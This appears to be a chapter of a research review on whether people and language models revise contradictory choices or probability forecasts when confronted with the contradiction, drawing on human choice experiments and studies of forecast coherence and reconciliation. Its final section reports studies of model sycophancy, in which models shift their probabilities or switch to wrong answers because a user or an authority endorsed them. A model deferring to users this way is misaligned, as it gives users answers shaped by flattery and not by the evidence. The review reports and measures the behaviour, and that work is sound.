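*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* confronted people with somebody else's principle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first found out which principles their participants accepted. They showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles, each circle standing for a gamble with prizes of up to $30. Participants decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves, and either decision could determine their pay.

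Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice, and six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". On average, about 85% of participants accepted a standard rule, and 11% accepted an opposite one.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many selected because people tend to break the rules on them. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

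Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen. In one example, a person had accepted the rule that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. From three gambles, the person picked a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 gamble, the person switched to the 40% chance of $6. The screen showed the rule next to the choices, with an explanation that following the rule would have led to a different choice. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

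| Rule | Conflicts | Left standing | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same choice gets the same answer every time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Removing an unwanted option changes nothing | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Replacing a part that two gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
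| Mixing two gambles with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| A gamble with better chances of high prizes is preferred | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both sides or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. They left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, and nearly half where the rule involved mixing gambles or comparing whole sets of chances. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people disagreed with those rules or couldn't see how their choices broke them. If they couldn't see the conflict, people should also find a mismatch like the one about wheat, which requires averaging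 over two cases, harder to recognise than two complementary probabilities that add up to 1.10.

Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% unresolved the first time a given rule came up and 65% the last time.

### Conflicting answers without a stated rule

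Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments, describing the same investments in several ways and never showing the students a rule. One plan, for example, had a 50% chance of paying $150,000 a year and otherwise led to a second coin flip between $108,000 and $52,000. In the one-step description, the same plan had a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1% of the initial choices between such plans differed between the two descriptions.

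When a student's answers differed, the software put both on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could then pick either one. They could also change their minds and keep both, or swap both.

The returning students made their answers consistent in 46.0% of these confrontations. They more often fixed circular preferences, in which they had chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered the chance to rank such options, they did so 72.9% of the time.

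Benjamin and colleagues expected that students who revised their answers would choose the one they had given to the simpler description, but found no sign of this. Advisers who used only the simpler description to save time would not reliably get the answer people settle on after seeing both.

When students left a conflict unresolved, they said in 56.8% of cases that the situations really were different, and in 24.9% that some of the options were equally good to them. Those who revised said they had made a mistake (45.7%) or that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted (38.4%). Students who said their wants had changed seem to have been forming a preference during the procedure, like the expert who had never connected solar energy with oil shortages.

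The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 11.0% during the first session. In a second session two to four weeks later, it fell from 15.1% to 8.4%. Most of the students saw different sums of money the second time, so they can't simply have remembered their answers.

### What participants think the experimenter wants

Someone who reads "you chose A here but B there" may reasonably conclude that the experimenter disapproves, and make the two answers match for that reason alone. Psychologists call this *experimenter demand*. It is hard to remove because, as Slovic and Tversky recognised, the more thoroughly experimenters explain a rule, the more obvious it becomes which answer they favour.

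Both newer experiments tried to keep the wording neutral. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants only that the rule would have chosen something different, and used identical language for the standard and opposite rules. Benjamin and colleagues say they were less successful, because their message joined the two answers with "but", which suggests an error. They recommend "and" for future experiments. They also gave matching options the same letters across different descriptions, so a student could make the answers consistent by matching letters, without thinking about retirement.

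Participants could also keep both answers, and they often did. The pressure to revise was therefore not irresistible, but this doesn't show why other people revised. Only 0.6% of the students' explanations for revising were that they had chosen what the experimenters wanted. Students who kept their conflicting answers gave that explanation slightly more often (2.6%). These figures are weak evidence against compliance, because people who follow a hint may not notice it or want to admit it.

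Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, so an invitation to reconsider isn't enough to make people revise. But because these screens didn't mention a conflict, they can't show whether people who revised their conflicting answers were responding to the conflict or to the suggestion that they had done something wrong.

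An experimenter can also let people revise their choices without pointing out any contradiction. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency with the standard theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. People evidently correct some of their inconsistencies when they are simply given a chance to reconsider.

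The opposite rules are the most informative control, because nobody has a good reason to obey them. In the Ohio State experiment, people who had accepted an opposite rule changed their choices to fit it in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the standard rules. People who accept an opposite rule might be unusually compliant or confused, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also looked only at those who had accepted both a standard rule and its opposite. This group changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40% of conflicts and the opposite rule in 19%. If the figure for opposite rules measures confusion and a general willingness to go along, these don't account for a good part of the revision toward the standard rules. The most natural explanation for that part is that people agreed with the standard rules.

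The contrast comes mainly from the simplest rules. When the rule concerned an unwanted option, people changed their choices to fit it in 78% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 14%. For the rule about better chances of high prizes, people changed their choices to fit the rule less often (29%) than to fit its opposite (44%), though only 16 conflicts involved the opposite.

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a larger test of the rule about mixing gambles, which is close to Savage's, with 500 people online. Those who had accepted the rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and those who had accepted its opposite changed theirs to fit the opposite just as often. Online participants understood the task less well, and people with lower understanding scores were more likely to accept the opposite rule. For them, at least, revising a choice to fit the correct rule is not evidence that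 they understood why the rule is correct.

Two other results from the online experiment are also consistent with compliance. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the standard rule twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 seconds for those who rejected the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the fast responders may have had a stronger preference for the rule. They may also have been happy to follow the rule rather than decide for themselves. This seems true of one participant, who reported that the inconsistent choices had been the hardest to make and switched them all to the rule's answer.

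In Benjamin and colleagues' study, students' answers in the two sessions agreed somewhat more after revision (72.2%) than before it (68.1%). Students who only wanted to get rid of conflicts could have settled them one way in the first session and the other way in the second, so the increase suggests that some were correcting their answers. The increase is small, and a fixed habit such as always settling on the riskier option could also produce it, but the researchers found little support for simple habits of this sort.

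They also found that confrontation had no visible effect on violations of one principle, which requires people to make the same investment decision at 50 whether or not they turned down a safe option at 35. The violation rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, although students saw the same kind of screen with the same suggestive "but". If students had changed their answers only to comply, these violations should have fallen along with the others. The comparison isn't perfect, because students who fixed one conflict could create another when they revised a related answer.

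*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people break axioms of choice under risk by mistake or on purpose, so there is little evidence to settle the question. Benjamin and colleagues propose a sharper test in which two different options get the same label, so that participants appear to have contradicted themselves when they haven't. Anyone who "corrects" that contradiction is complying. An experimenter can run the same kind of test on a language model by showing it a wrong figure.

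## What happens when a model is asked to reconcile its own forecasts?

No published experiment appears to have shown a language model a probability derived from its own answers and asked it, in conversation, whether it stands by those answers. Among the studies that come close, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, tracked how models revise the probabilities they give to candidate answers on 4,975 reasoning problems. But the models received outside evidence before revising, such as a verifier's scores or retrieved text, whereas an implication of a model's own answers adds no outside evidence.

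Most of the relevant work tries to remove contradictions without such a conversation. In the wheat example, a user could ask all four questions in one message, before the model has answered any of them. The user could also paste the four earlier answers into a new conversation and tell the model to make them agree, or could adjust the numbers by formula without involving the model. Only pasting the answers back is close to a confrontation, because the model then has to choose which of its earlier answers to change. The other two procedures are useful for comparison because they show how much coherence is possible without the model revising its answers, and whether accuracy improves as well.

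### Asking related questions together

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each one, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation and without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. Every combination of these ranges except none and all four counts as an event, which gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 questions. In the basic version, they asked each question in a fresh session.

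The most coherent of the fifteen models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A bettor could still make a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2 cents per dollar staked against its answers, and at least one cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, the profit was about 20 cents. The models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in guaranteed profit and 32 in Brier score. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves accuracy little room to vary, but the contrast between a hundredfold range in coherence and a range of about a tenth in Brier score is still striking.

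Andrews and Sarkar then varied how many questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B at once. Incoherence fell when each message paired questions about an event and its complement, but rose when the paired events partly overlapped or were mutually exclusive. When one message listed all fourteen questions in random order, the guaranteed profit dropped almost to zero, and the remainder was about as large as rounding would produce.

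So a second question doesn't help by itself. A complement pair shows the model a rule that its two answers must follow, and the full list shows it everything it needs to answer coherently. A model that settles on probabilities for the four basic ranges can get the other ten answers by addition. Whether GPT-OSS-120B did this is unknown, but it could evidently give coherent answers when it saw the related questions together. Its contradictions in the basic version probably came from answering each question without seeing the others, not from an inability to add. The comparison measures guaranteed profit, though, so it doesn't show whether the coherent forecasts were any more accurate.

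The wheat contradiction involves a sum over two cases, and Andrews and Sarkar have evidence that forecasts are less consistent when such sums are involved. They compared sets of eight questions about a pair of stocks, with one question for each of the four ranges for one stock and four joint questions about both. In some sets, the joint questions divided a single range according to what the other stock did, so the four answers had to add up to the probability of that range. In other sets, each joint question concerned a different range, and no such sum applied. The guaranteed profit was 0.1 cents higher on average where the sum applied. In a similar test with one stock on two different days, it was 0.2 cents higher, which is as much as the whole average profit in the basic version.

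Estimates of quantities show much the same pattern. In *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026), models gave estimates for census tracts and for the smaller block groups that make them up. When the estimates came from separate calls, the sum of the block groups differed from the model's own tract estimate by a median of 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 27% to 29% for GPT-5.4. When they came from a single joint call, the median difference was zero.

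The benefit is less clear where models were already nearly coherent. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a list of every bird species he has seen. Models rated the probability that Tomasz belongs to a birdwatching club, that he drives a long-haul truck, that both are true, and that at least one is. Jhang calculated how far the probability of both exceeded that of the unlikely trucking job alone, which it should never do.

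Putting the four questions in one call lowered this figure by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. These reductions were statistically significant but smaller than the 5 points that Jhang chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest. For Sonnet and the higher Gemini setting, the figure was already below zero on average when the questions came separately, so at least part of the reduction may have come from changes to answers that already followed the rule rather than from corrections.

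Jhang's main experiments instead asked for several estimates of the *same* event. The idea comes from research on people, whose second guess can contain information the first one missed. Four mostly small models solved problems with a known correct probability. When they answered directly, they were off by 5.1 points on average. When the prompt asked for several candidate estimates, they were off by 7.8 points, and when it also asked for a weight on each candidate, by 10.5. When the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic in steps, they were off by 0.8.

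The request for weights had changed the estimates. A plain average of the same candidates gave almost the same result as the weighted average, so the weighting itself was not the cause. Asking a model for more numbers can therefore change its answers, and a user who collects extra judgments to look for contradictions may create some of them.

### The effect of irrelevant remarks

A confrontation also shows the model a new number, which may influence its answer regardless of where the number came from. In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven versions significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. In one of the two most harmful notes, the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting and added, "my gut says the probability is around 70%". In the other, the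 requester said only that they felt optimistic.

Even a small shift toward the requester's gut feeling can make a model's forecasts inconsistent. The requester attached the same 70% to all fourteen questions, so it applied to an event in one session and to its complement in another. If the model moves a tenth of the way from its own estimate toward 0.70, a probability p becomes 0.9p + 0.07. Nobody would notice anything odd in a single answer, but the probabilities of an event and its complement then sum to 0.9 + 2 × 0.07 = 1.04, and those of the four basic ranges sum to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor who sells equal bets on the four ranges can keep 0.18 / 4, or 4.5 cents per dollar staked, which is over twenty times the profit available against GPT-OSS-120B without the note.

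This can't be the whole explanation, because a note that the requester had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence. So did notes that a phone battery was at 70%, that the requester was afraid about the stock, and that they had a tenth of their savings in it. Andrews and Sarkar allow that some of these notes might carry information about the stock, since an optimistic investor may have reasons. But such information should move all fourteen answers together and leave them consistent.

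More useful additions to the prompt didn't reliably help either. Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of how many past returns lay in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment. It also rose when the prompt named the company, and rose more when a news headline was added. The model probably interpreted the advice or the headline a little differently in each session, which does no harm to a single forecast but makes fourteen related forecasts less likely to fit together.

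A model has more reason to consider the figure it is confronted with than a stranger's gut feeling, because that figure follows from what the model said. But anchoring alone could still move the model toward the figure.

### GPT-5.1 revises its own forecasts

Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a confrontation. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes questions about future events. Their test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from sources such as economic databases, all published between May and July 2026. Each question came with a cluster of related ones, such as its complement and versions with a stricter or looser threshold. Clusters averaged seven questions. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question separately, which produced the large contradictions described earlier.

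GPT-5.1 then received each cluster in a new call. The prompt contained the questions, their background and resolution criteria, the initial probabilities, and the rules those probabilities had to satisfy (for example, the probabilities of events 1 and 2 must sum to 1). Its instructions were to reassess every forecast in light of the others and not to make "arbitrary adjustments merely to force consistency". The reply had to satisfy all the rules and contain only numbers.

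GPT-5.1 removed every violation. Its Brier score on the original questions rose from 0.1517 to 0.1577, which is 3.98% worse.

A plausible reason for the loss is that GPT-5.1 had less information when it revised its forecasts than when it made them. It had read news articles when it made the forecasts, but it was told to use its judgment to revise them without seeing the articles or its own reasoning.

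Projection removed every violation too, but it improved the Brier score by 2.8%. The theorem of Predd and colleagues explains part of the contrast. Projection can't increase the total squared error over a cluster, but other coherent answers can. In the election example, a model could replace the conflicting 0.40 and 0.50 with the coherent pair 0.60 and 0.55. If the candidate then loses, the total squared error rises from 0.41 to 0.66.

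This experiment differs from a confrontation in several ways. The prompt didn't identify the forecasts as GPT-5.1's own. It gave GPT-5.1 rules and left it to find the contradictions, whereas a confrontation would show it a figure derived from its forecasts. GPT-5.1 also had no way to stand by its answers or dispute a rule. The rules covered complements, partitions and nested events but not conditional probabilities, so the experiment didn't test the kind of contradiction in the wheat example.

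In another version, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the reasoning behind all the forecasts in the cluster, without the list of rules. This time the Brier score improved by 5.83%, to 0.1428, but violations of the complement and partition rules fell by only 18%, and violations of the nesting rule by 2%. Seeing the reasoning may make a model more accurate, and seeing the rules may make it more coherent, but this comparison can't establish that because the two versions also differed in how GPT-5.1 replied. It returned the whole cluster in one reply when given the rules, but revised one question per call, while seeing the rest of the cluster, when given the reasoning. Given what happened when GPT-OSS-120B answered fourteen questions at once, a single reply might have been much more coherent even without the rules.

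### Where the gains in accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues' own solution was to train a smaller model as a reconciler. They took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and fine-tuned it on earlier questions whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the reconciler reads all the forecasts in the cluster and the reasoning behind them. The training minimized a weighted sum of three quantities:

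0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × squared change from the original forecasts + 0.33 × rule violations

The prompt asks the reconciler whether the event will happen, and the forecast is the probability it assigns to the word "yes" divided by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no". Over three training runs, the reconciler improved the Brier score by 9.3% on average and reduced violations by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule.

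The table compares the full reconciler with versions that lack one ingredient and with simpler methods. Negative percentages are improvements on the original forecasts. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in Brier score between each method and the full reconciler. A low p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two methods were equally accurate.

| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition violations | Nesting violations | p-value against full reconciler |
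|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% | |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% | 0.0002 |
| Reconciler trained without a penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% | 0.70 |
| Reconciler given ten forecasts of one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 with the rules, no reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | 0.0006 |
| GPT-5.1 with the reasoning, no rules | −5.8% | −18% | −2% | 0.17 |
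| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% | 0.21 |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | 0.0014 |

Yuan and colleagues tested the full reconciler against the original forecasts and found that all its improvements in accuracy and coherence were statistically significant. They tested the other methods only against the full reconciler. We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5.1 with the rules was less accurate than the reconciler, but its 4% loss relative to the original forecasts could be chance. So could the 5.8% gain when GPT-5.1 saw the reasoning. That gain is also not significantly different from the reconciler's 9.3%.

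Accuracy depended little on coherence. Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the reconciler kept nearly all of its gains in coherence but lost about 70% of its gain in accuracy. Without the penalty for violations, it was less coherent but no less accurate. When it read ten separate forecasts of one question, with no related questions to compare, it was almost as accurate as the full version. Reading the reasoning behind several forecasts, whether they were about the same event or different ones, seems to have improved accuracy much more than finding contradictions between them.

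Asking GPT-5.1 ten times and averaging the answers, without any reconciliation, produced a gain of 6.6%. So when a model gives a better second answer after being confronted, it might have done so without the confrontation.

The ten forecasts also help separate noise from persistent incoherence in real forecasting, as Potash did for self-contained problems. If the gap between two answers were pure noise, averaging ten independent runs would cut its square by 90%, and if it were entirely persistent, averaging wouldn't change it. For complements, the squared gap fell by 76%, so only about 15% of it was persistent. For partitions into three or more outcomes, it fell by 21%, so about 76% was persistent. If a user confronts this forecaster about an inconsistent pair of complements, the inconsistency will mostly be noise. If a partition's probabilities add up to far more or less than 1, asking again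 probably won't fix the problem. The pull toward the middle that Zhu and Griffiths describe could explain the difference.

One contradiction in these data did indicate which answer to prefer, and resolving it improved accuracy, but only on the complements of the benchmark's questions. Forecasts for an event and its complement have the same Brier score if their probabilities sum to 1. GPT-5.1's original forecasts scored 0.152 on the benchmark's questions and 0.176 on their complements, so it was noticeably worse at forecasting complements. Replacing each complement forecast with 1 minus the forecast for the benchmark's question would have improved the complement score by 14%. The reconciler improved it by 20%, presumably in part by bringing the worse answer into line with the better one.

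### Correcting the numbers by formula

ArbitrageForecaster, an older attempt that Paleka and colleagues built in 2024 around GPT-4o mini, makes a narrow, mechanical correction. To answer a question, it first writes a related one, such as the question's complement or a paraphrase. It gets GPT-4o mini's forecasts for both and, without showing the model any inconsistency between them, replaces them with the consistent prices used in the guaranteed-profit measure described earlier. It then returns the corrected probability for the original question.

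ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it enforces. Suppose GPT-4o mini gives a question a probability of 0.50, a paraphrase 0.60, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.70. When asked the original question, ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two probabilities and returns about 0.55. It combines the last two when asked the paraphrase, and returns about 0.65. The corrected answers are still ten points apart because each correction started from a different question.

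Repeating the correction on already corrected forecasts narrows such gaps but takes many more calls to the model. Paleka and colleagues used up to four rounds and found that the forecasts came steadily closer to satisfying the rule being corrected for. The gains were largest for complements, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the law of total probability, the rule the wheat judgments break. Correcting for both complements and paraphrases also worked, and the second correction did not undo the first.

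But the correction did not reliably improve results on held-out checks, which test rules it hadn't used, or make the forecasts more accurate. Although GPT-4o mini is now an old and weak model, the limitation has more to do with the formula than with the model, because combining two numbers adds no information about the event beyond what was in them.

Formulas sometimes work better than instructions. In Jhang's study, the same four models that struggled with weighted estimates also worked on problems with known answers, giving probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true. In one condition, Jhang told the models that the three probabilities had to sum to 100%. In the others, Jhang gave no such instruction, and the models answered either in one call or in a separate call for each option. Jhang then rescaled the answers in every condition to sum to 100%.

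| Condition | Average sum before rescaling | Error before rescaling | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, told to sum to 100% | 102.6% | 9.1 points | 8.7 points |
| One call, no instruction | 101.1% | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Separate calls, no instruction | 100.3% | 8.4 points | 7.0 points |

After rescaling, the models were more accurate without the instruction than with it, though the difference was only just significant for the two single-call conditions. The instruction didn't bring the sums closer to 100% on average, perhaps because each "answer" was a weighted average of several candidates. Having to make the probabilities sum to 100% may have distracted the models from the problem, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. It also found no reliable difference in how often the models gave the highest probability to the option that was actually most likely,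 so a user who only wanted to know which option to bet on might not notice a benefit.

With separate calls, rescaling reduced the error from 8.4 to 7.0 points. This agrees with the small gain from projection in real forecasting.

### Reminding a model of what it said before

Feeding a model's answers back to it is an older idea than today's chatbots. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tested Macaw, a question-answering model that could answer "yes" or "no" with a degree of confidence. They asked it about thousands of simple statements about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches, and stored the answers. Before each new question, they gave Macaw three of its earlier answers about the same animal or plant as context. For instance, Macaw answered that a swallow has gills, but changed its answer to no when given its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

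They also tried revising Macaw's answers with a program that held 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". The program assigned a penalty for each broken rule and for each answer it reversed, with a larger penalty for reversing answers Macaw had been more confident in. It then looked for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty. Lindley and colleagues similarly proposed correcting the shakiest judgments most, but here the answers were true or false.

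The table gives the F1 score after the last batch. This standard measure is high only if the system accepts most of the true statements and few false ones.

| System | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 |
| Reminders chosen at random from the same topic | 77.8 |
| Reminders most likely to clash with a wrong answer | 79.5 |
| Correction by the program | 85.8 |
| Correction and reminders together | 86.6 |

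Reminders about *other* animals and plants made no significant difference, so the improvement didn't come just from adding text to the prompt. The reminders that helped contained nothing that wasn't already in Macaw's earlier answers. Kassner and colleagues speculate that they may have directed Macaw's attention to a relevant fact or clarified an ambiguous word ("swallow" is also a verb).

This resembles confrontation more than any formula does, because the model itself gives the new answer, with its earlier ones as context. But nobody told Macaw that it had contradicted itself or asked it to revise anything, and the answers were about facts, with no probabilities to reconcile.

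Coherence and accuracy rose together here, unlike in several of the forecasting experiments, and Macaw's errors may explain why. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it answered yes to were true. For example, it answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. When two of its answers clashed, the mistake was therefore usually a "yes" that should have been a "no". Many of the rules barred two statements from both being true, and enforcing them corrected many more answers than it made wrong. Forecasts rarely have a consistent bias that such rules can correct. Potash's models, for example, were biased in different directions.

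Even with Macaw, the value of a reminder depended on the accuracy of the answer it repeated. When Kassner and colleagues asked every question again with reminders drawn from all of Macaw's uncorrected answers, the score reached only 74.5. It was higher when the reminders came from answers Macaw had given with the help of earlier reminders. Reminders could also spread an early mistake. Macaw correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but after a reminder that it had once said a poodle is not a mammal, it switched to saying that a poodle is not a dog, which was consistent with the earlier mistake but also wrong.

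## How can reasoned revision be told apart from agreement with the user?

A model that changes its answer after seeing a real contradiction has usually done something sensible, because at least one of the contradictory answers had to change. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting the answers a model changes when a user objects, but that count is close to useless for confrontation, because a model would score perfectly by defending every contradiction and badly by correcting all its mistakes. To find out whether a revision was reasoned, an experimenter has to send the same model another version of the message that differs in one respect and compare the results.

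### Why models might lean toward agreement

Most explanations of why models agree with users start with training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that both human raters and reward models tended to favour replies that affirmed the user's views.

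It is less clear which training step strengthens the habit. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation or both together were responsible. They propose a change to training that stops agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

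Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model without using human preferences. They sampled a group of answers to each question, had the model predict alongside each answer how the group would respond, and rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. On true/false questions, the share of answers that the model flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These figures don't show that the model would still accept a good correction, because a model that usually starts out right would also score better if it had merely become less willing to change its answers.

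### How much of the shift comes from the user?

A user's opinion can be evidence. Someone who writes "I think they'll reach a deal" may have noticed something the model missed, so some movement toward the user's view is reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate this movement from sycophancy by asking for the probability of the same outcome with three different prompts. The first contained no opinion, the second said that a person with a common first name expected the outcome, and the third replaced the name with "I". The difference between the answers to the last two prompts is the extra shift that occurs because the opinion is the user's.

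They also compared each answer with what the model's other judgments imply. They asked the model separately for the probability of the outcome before any evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule turns these into a probability for the outcome given the evidence.

Suppose a model reads half of a negotiation between two campers over firewood and water, and has to judge whether both will end up happy. The evidence is that both are willing to compromise. The model gives a happy ending a probability of 0.40 before hearing this. It gives the willingness to compromise a probability of 0.60 if the ending is happy and 0.20 if it isn't. Its own judgments then imply

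P(happy | compromise) = (0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

The model's direct answers might look like this:

| Opinion in the prompt | Answer | Log-odds | Gap from the implied 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.07 too low |
| Emma expects a happy ending | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.02 too low |
| The user expects a happy ending | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.08 too high |

The total shift is 0.69 in log-odds. About 0.21 of it would have occurred whoever held the opinion, and the other 0.48 occurs because the opinion is the user's. A count of changed yes/no answers would miss the shift, because the model rates a happy ending as more likely than not in every row. The model's estimate starts 0.07 below the implied probability and ends 0.08 above it, so the size of the gap barely changes. A model can therefore be quite sycophantic without becoming much less coherent.

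Atwell and colleagues asked models how conversations end, whether actions are moral, and whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. The table gives average shifts in log-odds, and the typical distance (root mean square) between a model's answers and the probabilities its other judgments implied.

| Model | Total shift | Somebody else's opinion | Extra shift for the user | Distance, no opinion | Distance, user's opinion |
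|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

(The parts don't always add up to the total in the published figures.)

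Every model moved further for the user than for a stranger, and all these extra shifts were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. Starting from 50%, the extra shift would take Llama 3.2 3B to 65% but GPT-4o mini only to 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement was a response to hearing any opinion, so it looks much less sycophantic than Phi-4 when the stranger is used for comparison, though it would otherwise look more sycophantic.

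The results in the last two columns weaken the case for quoting models' beliefs back to them. Before the user expressed an opinion, the models' answers already differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from what their other judgments implied, and the user's opinion changed this gap by at most 6 points. These models are small or old, and Potash's results suggest that current ones would do better.

Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far on the evidence, and reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. Part of this is inevitable, since raising an answer that is already too high always makes it worse. But because sycophancy can also reduce error, a confronted model that ends up closer to coherence may have moved there only because the user happened to push it in the right direction.

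The method has two possible problems. The user may know more than a stranger called Emma, particularly if the user is one of the campers, in which case some of the "extra" shift is justified. The implied probability also leaves out the opinion, so the method would count a model as wrong for sensibly giving the opinion some weight. Both problems are smaller when users are very unlikely to know anything that the model doesn't.

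Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on whichever of its own answers best fit its other judgments, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra shift in its answers when the opinion was the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift when the opinion was somebody else's rose from about zero to 0.66. So the model mostly stopped distinguishing between the user and other people, but its answers still shifted a good deal when anyone gave an opinion.

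The probability that Atwell and colleagues calculate is an implication in the same sense as in the wheat example, but they never show it to the model. Their experiment measures how a user's opinion affects incoherence. It doesn't test how a model responds when someone points out its incoherence.

### A habit that also makes models correctable

In the October 2026 paper that describes sycophancy as a form of updating, Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much emphasis on the user. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or "someone else", and far more often still when it came from an expert or a textbook. When the user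 and a professor endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often.

Models also followed a source more often if the prompt said it had been right 90% of the time rather than 20%. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, and most models were nearly as likely to accept such a result when a user merely reported it. A user who writes that a program calculated the 22% for wheat may therefore get more agreement than one who did the sum by hand, although the sum is the same.

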